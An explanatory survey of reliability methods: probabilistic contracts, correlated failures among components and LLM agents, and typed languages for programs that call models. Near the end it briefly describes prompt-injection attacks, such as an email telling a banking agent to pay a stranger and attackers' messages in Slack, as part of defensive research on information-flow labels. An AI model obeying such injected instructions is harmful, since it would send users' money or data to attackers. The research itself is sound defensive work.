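*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a component's operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, at night". A contract then combines a belief about how often each situation occurs with a belief about how reliable the component is in each one, and engineers can update the two separately. Evidence for these beliefs can come from tests or from vehicles in which the component runs without controlling anything.

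After r successes and s failures in a situation, the belief that the component works, the belief that it doesn't, and the remaining uncertainty are

r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2).

The estimated reliability is the first of these plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. Without any data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 50%. If the situation is not known for certain, the method splits the evidence according to the probability of each possibility. For example, if there is an 80% probability that it was raining when a failure occurred, the method adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

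Herd and colleagues began with simulated data in which they had set the failure rate for each of eight situations. After 5,000 rounds, the estimates were close to the true rates and the uncertainty was greatest for the rarest situations. They then applied the method to YOLOv12, a widely used type of image detector, which they had trained on photographs of road traffic. These are the results for finding people:

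| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The figure for all photographs is close to the one for clear days and hides the poor result in fog. The sample of 22 people is small, but if the true rate were 65% and each detection were independent, the chance of finding 5 or fewer of them would be below 1 in 10,000. The detections may not be independent, however, because several of the 22 people could appear in the same photograph.

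Herd and colleagues also combine the estimates for each situation into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people, the overall estimate is 65.3%, the same as the pooled count gives, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large because it includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they arise. A customer whose conditions differ from those in the dataset can reweight the separate estimates to match.

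### How far the beliefs can be trusted

With little data, the estimates depend on the prior, which is the share of the uncertainty that counts in the component's favour. When Herd and colleagues raised the prior from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate for clear days hardly changed, but the estimate for fog rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. They had only one case of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method gives an estimate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than reporting that the detector never finds trucks on foggy nights.

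Mislabelled situations are a greater danger. When Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day evidence into other situations, the estimates there became too optimistic. Their formula suggests that such errors can also produce false precision in rare situations, although they conclude that the errors do not, and that they mainly blur the differences between situations. Suppose 42 of the 4,242 clear-day cases, or 1%, are wrongly labelled as fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector found the person in 27 of those 42. The estimate for fog doubles from 25% to 50%, while its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030 and would fall further with more mislabelled cases.

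Old evidence also keeps its full weight after the component or its surroundings change. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 combinations, many of which will have almost no data. Herd and colleagues suggest organising the situations in a hierarchy or modelling the conditions' effects separately.

CUBICS includes a trained model but evaluates one component at a time, leaving the composition of several contracts to future work. In principle, a detector's guarantee could serve as evidence for a downstream planner's assumption. ScenicProver has rules for composition, but its case studies include no trained model.

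### The model of the surroundings

Each of these probabilities depends on a description of the environment. Delahaye and Caillaud's contracts describe it with a distribution over the random inputs, the contracts of Li, Nuzzo and colleagues with noise in the system's equations, and ScenicProver with a program that generates scenes and a simulator that runs them. Vin and colleagues state that their bounds hold for the simulated system, and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

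Field data makes CUBICS less dependent on a simulator, but somebody still has to list the situations. The overall estimate assumes the list is complete, so it doesn't account for conditions nobody has thought of. A situation may also be too broad. Herd and colleagues give the example of pedestrians in dark clothing at night, whom a detector may miss more often than its average for "night".

Engineers can correct some errors in the description without new tests. In the braking study, 35% of scenes were within both sensors' rated conditions. If a manufacturer sells the car in a region where rain and snow reduce this share to 10%, the bound for the perception system becomes roughly

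0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.9334 = 0.94,

down from about 0.96. This assumes that the 93.34% still applies to the other scenes. Vin and colleagues measured that figure with a particular mix of rain, snow and narrow vehicles, so if the region has heavier snow than any scene in their program, the manufacturer has to test the perception system again.

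## When components fail together

ScenicProver adds the failure rates of joined components, while Delahaye and Caillaud multiply the components' reliability levels and require independent inputs. The rules differ because the separate reliabilities of two components don't determine how often both will work. If two components each succeed in 90% of runs, how often both succeed depends on how often they fail in the same run.

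| When the failures occur | Both succeed | One fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Independently | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Always in the same run | 90% | 0% | 10% |

An engineer who knows only the two reliabilities can therefore conclude that the components succeed together in 80% to 90% of runs and fail together in 0% to 10%.

### Chains and backups

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of success, and let c be the covariance, which is positive when failures coincide more often than they would by chance. Then

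P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c, P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c.

Both probabilities rise by c. If c is 0.05, both components succeed in 86% of runs instead of 81%, and both fail in 6% instead of 1%. In a chain where both must work, multiplying their reliabilities therefore underestimates the reliability of the system. If one component is a backup for the other, the system fails six times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

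*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with a measured correlation of 0.298 between the errors of two steps. If each step fails 5% of the time, at least one fails in 8.3% of runs, compared with 9.75% under independence. Both fail in 1.7% of runs, 6.7 times the rate under independence.

For m components, the possible range for a chain is

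max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ).

These are the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is ScenicProver's rule extended to any number of components. At the upper bound, the other components fail only in runs where the least reliable one also fails. Both extremes are possible, so narrowing the range requires more information.

The lower bound is often useless. Ten components that each succeed in 90% of runs could each fail in a different tenth of the runs, so every run would contain a failure and the bound is zero. If the failures were independent, all ten components would succeed together in 35% of runs. The bound is zero whenever the average reliability of m components is at most 1 − 1/m, which is 75% for four components.

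### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Developers often join language-model agents into pipelines, so they need a rule for combining the agents' reliabilities. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts Meyer's design by contract to this case. A contract lists preconditions, constraints and recovery actions. A hard constraint, such as a refund agent's spending limit, must hold at every step. An agent may break a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers soon enough.

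An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" its contract if, given that the preconditions hold at the start, each of these statements is true with probability at least p:

- Every hard constraint holds throughout the session.
- Whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft constraint indefinitely, but if it breaks two, it has three steps to recover. Since p is conditional on the preconditions, it corresponds to P(G | A) in the previous section, not to the implication score.

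The recovery window matters most in long sessions. If an agent complies with probability 99% at each step, independently of the others, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If it also recovers in time from 95% of violations, the chance that it fails to recover from at least one is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5%. Recovery can't help with hard constraints, because a single violation breaches the contract.

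For a chain in which agent A passes its work to agent B, Bhardwaj derives

p ≥ p_A · p_B · p_h,

where p_h is the probability that the handoff succeeds. The proof assumes that once B has received an acceptable input, its chance of meeting its contract doesn't depend on what happened inside A. With five agents at 95% and four handoffs at 98%, the formula gives 71%. Adding up the failure rates instead gives a lower bound of 67% without any assumption about independence, so for a short chain of reliable agents the assumption makes little difference.

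Bhardwaj states that agents from different providers meet the independence condition, and warns that the product is too optimistic for agents that share a model. This warning is backwards for a chain of two agents, where shared failures make the product too low. The paper does not test whether the independence condition holds.

### A test with 18,000 missions

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did test it in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They preregistered the main experiment, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting results. Two agents worked in sequence on synthetic retail and financial tasks, such as order arithmetic and applying a refund policy, and ordinary code checked each agent's work against its hard constraints. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor,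 or a Google model. Each of the three pairings ran 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 73.5% | 131 |
| Different vendor | 36.9% | 79.5% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It is 1 if the agents fail independently. Using a different model clearly reduced the association, but even between agents from different vendors, failures were very far from independent.

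The researchers had predicted that the association would fall again when the vendor changed as well, but it did not do so consistently. The odds ratios for the pair from different vendors and the pair of different models from one vendor were too close to distinguish statistically. The share of joint failures was higher for the pair from different vendors, but that comparison is misleading. The smaller model in the single-vendor pair was weaker and failed alone on 757 missions, which lowered that pair's overlap without making the agents' mistakes any less related. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in failure rates, though the researchers disclose that they chose to emphasise it after seeing the data.

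The experiment also shows that assuming independence can make a system look either less or more reliable than it is, depending on how its agents are combined. In pairs that used the same model, both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions, whereas multiplying their reliabilities gives 38.1%. Multiplication would therefore greatly underestimate the reliability of a chain that needs both agents to succeed. But both agents failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with 14.6% under independence, so a second agent installed as a backup would have been much less useful than the calculation suggested.

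### How far the 90% figure carries

Some of the joint failures in the main experiment may not come from shared weaknesses, because the second agent received the first one's work and could fail as a result of its mistakes. A secondary experiment avoided this problem by having three agents work on each mission without seeing one another's output. Two of them always ran Mistral Small, and those two failed together on 83% to 85% of the missions where either failed, whichever model the third agent used. This is a better estimate of how much two copies of the model share weaknesses, although some missions may be too hard for any model of this size.

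A model that fails more than a third of its missions is also a poor guide to systems people would rely on. When the researchers used Grok 4.5 as the first agent, it failed only 1.7% of missions, and the Mistral agent after it failed 5.9%. Of the missions where at least one agent failed, both failed on 29%. The failures were still strongly associated, but both agents failed on only 33 missions, and because they ran in sequence, one agent's error could have caused the other's.

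Voting helps little with such weak agents, even if they are independent. A majority vote among three independent agents that each succeed 61% of the time fails 34% of the time, compared with 39% for a single agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate a failure rate of about 37% for agents as closely associated as theirs, under one of several possible joint distributions.

The authors are independent researchers, and the lead author is affiliated with the company that develops the software they evaluate. They recorded their predictions in their own code repository, not with an outside registry. However, they report the failed prediction about vendors, and no language model was used in the scoring. The comparison between one model and two is convincing for these tasks, but the comparison between vendors uses only one substitute model of each kind, and both differed from Mistral Small in ability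 as well as origin.

### A floor from measured joint successes

If independence is false and the Fréchet bound is zero, an engineer can measure how often components succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues turn such measurements into a certified lower bound on the probability that all components succeed. They demonstrate the method on data they call four-stage, but the data came from four copies of Mistral Small working separately on the same 717 missions.

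1. Record which agents succeeded on each mission.
2. Count how often each agent succeeded, how often each pair did, and how often each group of three did. Four agents give 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 frequencies.
3. Put a confidence interval around each frequency, wide enough that all 14 intervals contain the true values with 95% confidence.
4. List the 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and treat their probabilities as unknowns that are at least zero and add up to 1.
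5. Among all probabilities that agree with the 14 intervals, find those that make success by all four agents least likely. That minimum is the floor.

Every frequency is a sum of some of the 16 unknowns, so the last step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. The method assumes that the missions are independent draws from the same distribution, but it assumes nothing about how failures are related. If the intervals contain the true frequencies, the true distribution is one of the candidates, so the worst candidate is at least as bad as the true one.

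The single and pairwise frequencies alone gave a lower bound of 24.55% on the probability that all four agents succeed. Adding the four frequencies for groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. All four agents actually succeeded on 53.3% of missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited sample size, because exact values of the 14 frequencies would confine the probability to between 52.7% and 53.4%.

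In this demonstration, a direct count was easier and gave a better result. All four agents had worked on the same missions, so the researchers could count how often all four succeeded. The ordinary 95% lower limit on that success rate is about 0.50, well above 0.4116. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct count whenever someone has run the whole system. The linear program is useful when engineers have tested components in pairs or threes but never all together. It is practical only for small systems, because the number of patterns of success and failure doubles with each component and exceeds a thousand with ten components.

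The floor is for the probability that every component succeeds, as a chain requires. For a system with backups, an engineer would instead use the same unknowns and intervals to find the highest probability that too many components fail. Either result applies only to the model versions, tasks and arrangement tested.

### Checking a running system

Bhardwaj and colleagues also describe a test of the whole system that a team can check after every mission and stop whenever it likes. To certify a success rate above 80%, the team might start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and halve it after each failure. The team certifies the system if the score reaches 20, for example after 26 successes in a row.

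If the chance of success, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 80%, the score can't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The score reached 20 in 4.7% of 8,000 simulated sequences with a success rate of exactly 80%. Only the result of the whole system enters the score, so the bound holds however the components depend on one another.

### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

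Engineers often estimate unmeasured joint failure rates by fitting a model of how failures depend on each other. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which gives each component a hidden score that combines a factor shared by all components with random variation of its own. A component fails if its score falls below a threshold. Engineers set the strength of the shared factor to match the joint failure rates measured for pairs of components.

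Suppose three components each succeed in 60% of runs, and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. The fitted copula gives a 39.2% chance that all three succeed, but any figure from 33.0% to 46.5% is consistent with the measurements. The 33.0% minimum comes from the 60% of runs in which the first component succeeds. Those runs include the 46.5% in which the second also succeeds and the 46.5% in which the third does, so the two groups must overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0% of all runs.

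Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a system with the 33.0% rate and calculated a 95% lower confidence limit from the fitted copula. With 250 runs, the limit was at or below the true rate in only 36% of repetitions. With 2,000 runs, that fell to 1%, because the extra data narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong rate, 39.2%. When the data did come from a Gaussian copula, the limit was correct in 94% to 96% of repetitions. The two systems had identical single and pairwise success rates, so checking those rates could not have revealed the problem.

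The same mistake affects backups. Under the fitted copula, all three components fail together in 20.4% of runs, but in the simulated system they do so in 26.5%. The simulated system is the worst one consistent with the measurements, so the experiment shows that a fitted copula can underestimate joint failures, but not how common this is.

Real models also appear to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas copulas fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1% to 2.6%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but all of it is above the predictions. An error in the answer key would also make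 every model appear to fail the same problem, which could inflate the rate.

Any method that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, must fail when all the models fail. Here, that limits accuracy to 94.8%. Chen also proves that for three or more models, correlations between pairs aren't enough to determine this limit, as the example with three components illustrates.

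### Shared mistakes across language models

The high association between agents from different vendors fits the results of larger surveys. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second collection with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

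Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to detect the ones that remain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

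9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On another set of items, the panel scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

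The study treated the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most people did not choose. This makes the test a poor measure of how often the models get facts wrong, but a panel meant to reproduce human judgements would have the same problem.

### Choosing a second model

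A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer joint errors, because the new model may make more errors of its own. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂)).

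If two components each have a 20% error rate, reducing the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by replacing one model lowers the probability that both fail from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the replacement model's error rate is 22%, the probability falls only to 8.7%.

They found much the same in pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the joint error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer choosing a second model should therefore measure how often both models fail, rather than rely on the vendor's name or the correlation alone.

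Measuring joint errors usually requires knowing the correct answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some without them. They give both models two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs in which this happens is a lower bound on the joint error rate. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could show that at least 11% were. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

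Systems that ask a person to review a case only when two components disagree also miss such errors. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied two conventional learned classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks and found that 57.2% of the system's errors occurred when the classifiers agreed. Making the classifiers more accurate increased the correlation between their errors and left fewer disagreements for a person to review.

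Redundancy can still help when failures are only partly shared. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) used 23 models to write many versions of the same program, and groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were more reliable on average than single versions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the benefit in advance by assuming that some fraction of the strongest agent's failures have a cause that makes all three agents fail.

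Suppose three agents vote and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, at least two fail in 2.8% of cases. If 3 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared cause and the rest are independent, the figure is about 4.4%. That is less than half the failure rate of one agent, but adding more agents cannot bring it below 3%. The component that counts the votes can fail too, and its failure rate sets another minimum.

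## Formal languages for programs that call a model

The code that counts votes from three models is ordinary code, so engineers can prove what it does with any votes it receives, even if nobody can predict those votes. Several research groups have designed programming languages around this idea. They treat the model as a black box whose inputs and outputs have known types, and they define exactly how everything around it behaves. They then prove properties that hold whatever the model answers.

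### Types and steps

A type is a kind of value, such as text or a number. A type system is a set of rules for working out the type of each part of a program before the program runs. Take a program that asks a model to summarise a document d and then counts the words in the summary:

count(summarise(d)).

The model call, summarise, has the type Text → Text, and count has the type Text → Number. If f has the type A → B and x has the type A, then f(x) has the type B. So summarise(d) is text, and the whole program produces a number. A type checker would reject summarise(count(d)), because count(d) is a number and summarise takes text.

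An operational semantics is a set of rules for how a program runs, one step at a time. If d is a weather report, a run might be

count(summarise(d)) → count("Rain is likely.") → 3.

The rule for the model call lets any text replace the call. Since count works on any text, the program produces a number even if the summary is nonsense.

Programmers already write some checks like this by hand. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines real agent programs and reports 284 checks that a model's reply has the right form or type. The programmers wrote no checks for 67% of the constraints in their prompts, including 268 that ordinary code could have checked.

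### Loops and guards in λ_A

Developers often set up a language-model agent with a configuration file that names a model, a prompt, some tools and a step limit. *λ_A* (Qin Liu, 2026) gives such files an exact meaning by translating them into a lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs are built from functions. Every model call has the type Str → Str, meaning that it takes text and returns text. A guard runs part of a program and tests the result, for example by checking the earlier rule that an invoice's total must equal the net sum plus the tax. If the test fails, the program stops with an error.

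An agent's loop has a limit n. Leaving out some notation, the rules for running a loop with body e on a value v are

fixₙ e v → e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v if n > 0, and fix₀ e v → v.

In each round, the body receives a copy of the loop whose limit is one lower. The body can either call this copy to continue or return a result. When the limit reaches zero, the loop returns its current value. An agent therefore returns text whether it finishes or runs out of steps, and an answer has the same type as a half-written note.

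Liu proves type safety in two parts. A well-typed program that has not finished can always take another step, unless a guard has failed, and no step changes the program's type. A program of type Str therefore ends with text or stops at a failed guard.

The second main result is that a loop with limit n ends after at most n rounds if every model and tool call returns. This bound holds when the body calls the loop at most once per round, as an agent's loop normally does. A body that calls the loop twice has the same type but can run up to 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is more than a million for n = 20.

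Liu uses the limit to estimate costs in advance, calculating that 20 rounds at $0.01 per call cost at most $0.20. But a round can include a call to a model and another to a tool, and Liu's tests of the bound allow two calls per round. If each call costs $0.01, the budget should be $0.40.

Coq, a program that checks proofs, has verified these results. The proofs treat model and tool calls as functions that always return, but Liu acknowledges that real services may time out or refuse requests.

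### What 94.1% of configurations lack

Liu also used the semantics to build a tool that looks for errors in a configuration file without running the agent. One such error is a loop in which every branch calls the loop again, so the agent can stop only by running out of steps. The tool reported at least one error in 786 (94.1%) of 835 agent configurations from GitHub.

Liu calls these configurations "structurally incomplete", but the agents may still work, because developers often put part of an agent's definition in Python code, which the tool did not read. More than half of the files came from CrewAI, a framework that defines tools in Python, so its configuration files omit them by design. Liu checked 50 randomly chosen errors from other frameworks by hand. The information was missing in 27 cases and supplied elsewhere in the other 23, so the tool's precision was 54%. When the tool also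 read the Python code, it no longer reported 22 of the 23 false alarms, and precision rose to 96%. In a second sample of 175 errors, reading the code raised precision from 51% to 100%.

The two samples differ more than their overall rates of real errors, 54% and 51%, suggest. The first left out CrewAI, while the second included 75 errors from CrewAI files, of which only about 5% were real. For the second sample's overall rate to be 51%, about 86% of its other errors must have been real, compared with 54% in the first. Applying these rates to the flagged files suggests that 25% to 40% of the 835 configurations really lack something, which is far below 94.1%. This estimate is rough because one file can contain several errors.

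The count of the most common error fell even more. The tool first reported 483 configurations without a "terminate" tool, which an agent calls when it has finished. Liu then found that 300 of these relied on their framework to stop the agent and 95 had a step limit. That left 88, or 10.5% of all the configurations, with no visible way to stop the agent.

Liu proves that every error the tool reports is a real defect in the translated program. This is compatible with the tool's precision of 54%, because the defect may be absent from the original program, for example if the tool translated only half of an agent's definition. Liu tested the translation on 125 cases but could not prove it faithful, because the frameworks have no formal semantics to compare it with.

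### When the model's answers are random

Liu's proofs cover only model calls that return one fixed text. Liu associates this with a temperature of 0, although commercial services often vary their answers even at that setting, as described earlier. Liu suggests that this case covers most practical use because 72% of the configurations that specify a temperature set it to 0.3 or lower, but a model at 0.3 still samples words at random.

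Type safety hardly depends on this assumption, because a randomly chosen answer is still text. It matters more for deciding which programs are equivalent. If a call always returns the same answer, asking a model three times and taking the majority is equivalent to asking once, so software that simplifies programs could remove two of the calls. If answers are random, removing those calls would lose the benefit of voting. Liu leaves the probabilistic version to future work.

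*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives probabilistic rules for a similar but untyped language. Each reply has a probability that depends on the conversation so far, and the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its replies. If a model answers "refund" with probability 0.9, and then "€40" with probability 0.8, that run has probability 0.72. The probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that end in it. The total over all results can be less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program never finishes.

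Nobody knows all these probabilities for a real model, but Garby and colleagues can prove how they relate to one another. Every value carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from the value inherits the label. They prove that changing the untrusted inputs cannot affect results without the untrusted label, except by changing how often the program finishes. If the program fails to finish in 2% of runs with one untrusted input and 4% with another, the differences in the probability of each of these results add up to at most 6 percentage points.

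This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. If a banking agent reads an email with instructions to send money to a stranger, its later replies in that conversation are labeled untrusted, and the payment tool can refuse them. An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in a banking test. The labels record where information came from, so a wrong account balance from the bank's own database would still count as trusted.

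### Agents that answer with a typed program

λ_A gives every model call the same type. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, let the programmer choose the type of the result, and require the agent to answer by writing a program of that type. Their system, Elba, uses Haskell, a language in which a program's type also shows what side effects it may have, such as writing to a file.

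In their main example, an agent compiles a bibliography and must take every entry from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The programmer provides functions that search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to a file. A fetched entry has the type Trusted Bib. The agent cannot create a value of that type in any other way, and the append function accepts nothing else. The programmer also requires the agent's program to have the type BibIO, which allows it to use these three functions and any calculation without side effects, but not Haskell's general function for writing files.

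1. The model writes a program.
2. The type checker compares it with the required type. If it doesn't fit, the model receives the error message and tries again.
3. Elba runs the program only once it fits.

The check accepts a program that finds the earliest paper on a topic and appends its entry. If a program instead writes an invented entry straight to the file, step 2 rejects it before it takes any action.

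Formally, an agent call has a return type t and a depth limit n:

agentₜⁿ : Defs → Prompt → Option t.

Defs lists the functions that the generated program may use, and Option t means that the call returns either a result of type t or nothing. The generated program can call agents, for example to read search results before deciding what to do next. Each called agent has a lower depth limit than its caller, and a call with limit 0 returns nothing, so the chain of agents must end. An agent can tighten the restrictions on the agents it calls but cannot loosen its own.

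Zhou and colleagues prove that if Haskell's types enforce a property for every ordinary program, they also enforce it for programs with agent calls. The proof represents the model as an arbitrary function that may return any program. Every program that passes the type checker already has the property, so any such program the model writes has it too, whether the model is careless or malicious. The guarantee depends on the type checker and the library functions, which people have to write correctly.

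The depth limit does not prevent other endless loops. Haskell allows a program to run forever, and Zhou and colleagues list termination among the guarantees that richer types could add.

In a test on 100 topics, the bibliography agent wrote 925 citations, all with the right authors, year and identifier. A conventional agent with a web search tool made mistakes in 19 of its 1,002 citations, but it did not have the DBLP functions, so part of the difference may come from its sources. The types also guarantee less than a user wants from a bibliography, because a program can have the type BibIO even if it appends real papers on the wrong topic or does nothing.

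Strict rules can also block legitimate work. In a test with 21 tasks in the messaging service Slack, four models each completed 8 to 10 tasks when Elba used types and run-time checks to enforce rules about the flow of information, and 14 to 18 when it did not. In another test, the researchers made agents obey any attacker's message they read. None of 2,940 attacks succeeded with the rules, but up to 42% succeeded without them, depending on the model.

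In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) restrict which parts of the surrounding program a prompt can affect. In their formal design, a prompt can read and change only the variables the programmer has marked for it, and can jump only to listed points, such as the end of a loop. Their practical version also lets the model run Python code, which raised one model's score on a set of test programs from 60% to 85%. They describe this version's safety mechanisms as incomplete.

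### Agents that wait for each other

When several agents run at once, they may deadlock, each waiting for another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the classic example, in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs two forks to eat, so if all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can pick up a second one.

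When five copies of a model acted simultaneously, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, counting runs that timed out. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%. The researchers then told the Gemini agents in odd-numbered seats to take the left fork first and those in even-numbered seats to take the right. If every agent follows this instruction, they can't all end up waiting for each other in a circle. None of the next 20 runs deadlocked, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a deadlock rate as high as 16%, and nothing forced the agents to follow the instruction.

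*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) takes the choice away from the agents. Message sequence charts are a telecommunications standard for drawing protocols, with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. In the paper's system, ZipperGen, a developer writes one global workflow in this style, specifying who sends what to whom, in what order, and which participant makes each decision. Model calls, tools and human decisions appear as functions with typed inputs and outputs. ZipperGen then "projects" the workflow onto each participant, producing a local program with only the steps that participant takes part in.

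### Two models agree on a diagnosis

Bollig and colleagues illustrate the method with two language models that decide whether a patient has a condition such as sepsis. The user sends the patient's notes to both, and each assesses them without seeing the other's verdict. If they disagree, they exchange reasons and reconsider, up to a maximum number of rounds. These are the main steps of the two projected programs:

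| Stage | LLM1 | LLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Receive the notes and assess them | Receive the notes and assess them |
| Comparison | Receive LLM2's verdict and compare it | Send its verdict |
| Decision | Decide whether to continue and tell LLM2 | Receive the decision |
| Another round | Send its verdict and reasons, receive LLM2's, reconsider | Receive LLM1's verdict and reasons, send its own, reconsider |
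| End | Choose the result and send it to the user | Stop |

After another round, both programs return to the comparison.

Programmers who wrote the two programs separately could easily cause a deadlock. If each program began a new round by waiting for the other's reasons, neither would ever send any. Projection avoids this by turning each message in the global workflow into a send in one program and a matching receive in the other, keeping the workflow's order.

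The decision to continue depends on whether the verdicts agree and how many rounds have passed, and only LLM1 has this information. If LLM1 simply stopped, LLM2 would keep waiting for the next message. ZipperGen therefore adds a control message that signals LLM2 each time to continue or stop. The user's program takes no part in the loop, so it doesn't receive these messages.

Bollig and colleagues prove that any unfinished run of the projected programs can be extended to a complete one, and they checked the proof in Lean. The hard case is when one agent has started the next part of the workflow while another is still working on the previous part. They show that the agents still on the previous part can always finish it in a way that fits the work already under way. The proof doesn't depend on what the verdicts are, so the guarantee holds whatever the models output.

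The guarantee assumes that every loop eventually ends and every call returns. In the diagnosis workflow, a counter limits the rounds. A maximum of three rounds allows two initial assessments and up to six reconsiderations, or at most eight model calls. But if LLM2's model never replies, LLM1 will wait forever for LLM2's verdict, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The proof also covers only waiting for messages, so two agents whose tools each lock a file that the other needs could still block each other, as the philosophers do.

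ZipperGen fixes the order of steps in a workflow by generating the agents' programs. *Concordat* (2026) instead enforces an order while an agent runs, by changing what the model is offered at each turn.

### Correct workflows with wrong answers

ZipperGen also lets a model write a workflow while the system is running. It checks the workflow's syntax and types before projecting it, so the guarantee against deadlock still applies. Bollig and colleagues tested this by asking six models for workflows that divide a calculation among three agents:

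(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x), with x = 2 or x = 3.

When x is 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions define the whole expression as 0 in that case. Each model had five runs for each value of x, with up to eight attempts per run. Three of the models never produced a workflow that passed the checks. The other three produced 28 workflows that passed, and all 28 ran to the end, but only 22 gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 passed the checks on the first attempt in all ten of its runs, but four of its answers were wrong. The faulty workflows replaced only the division with 0 and returned −10.

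These are older models and the sample is small, but a better type checker would not have caught the mistake, because 0 and −10 are both numbers. A guard could catch it only if someone correctly wrote down the rule for division by zero, which was already in the model's instructions.

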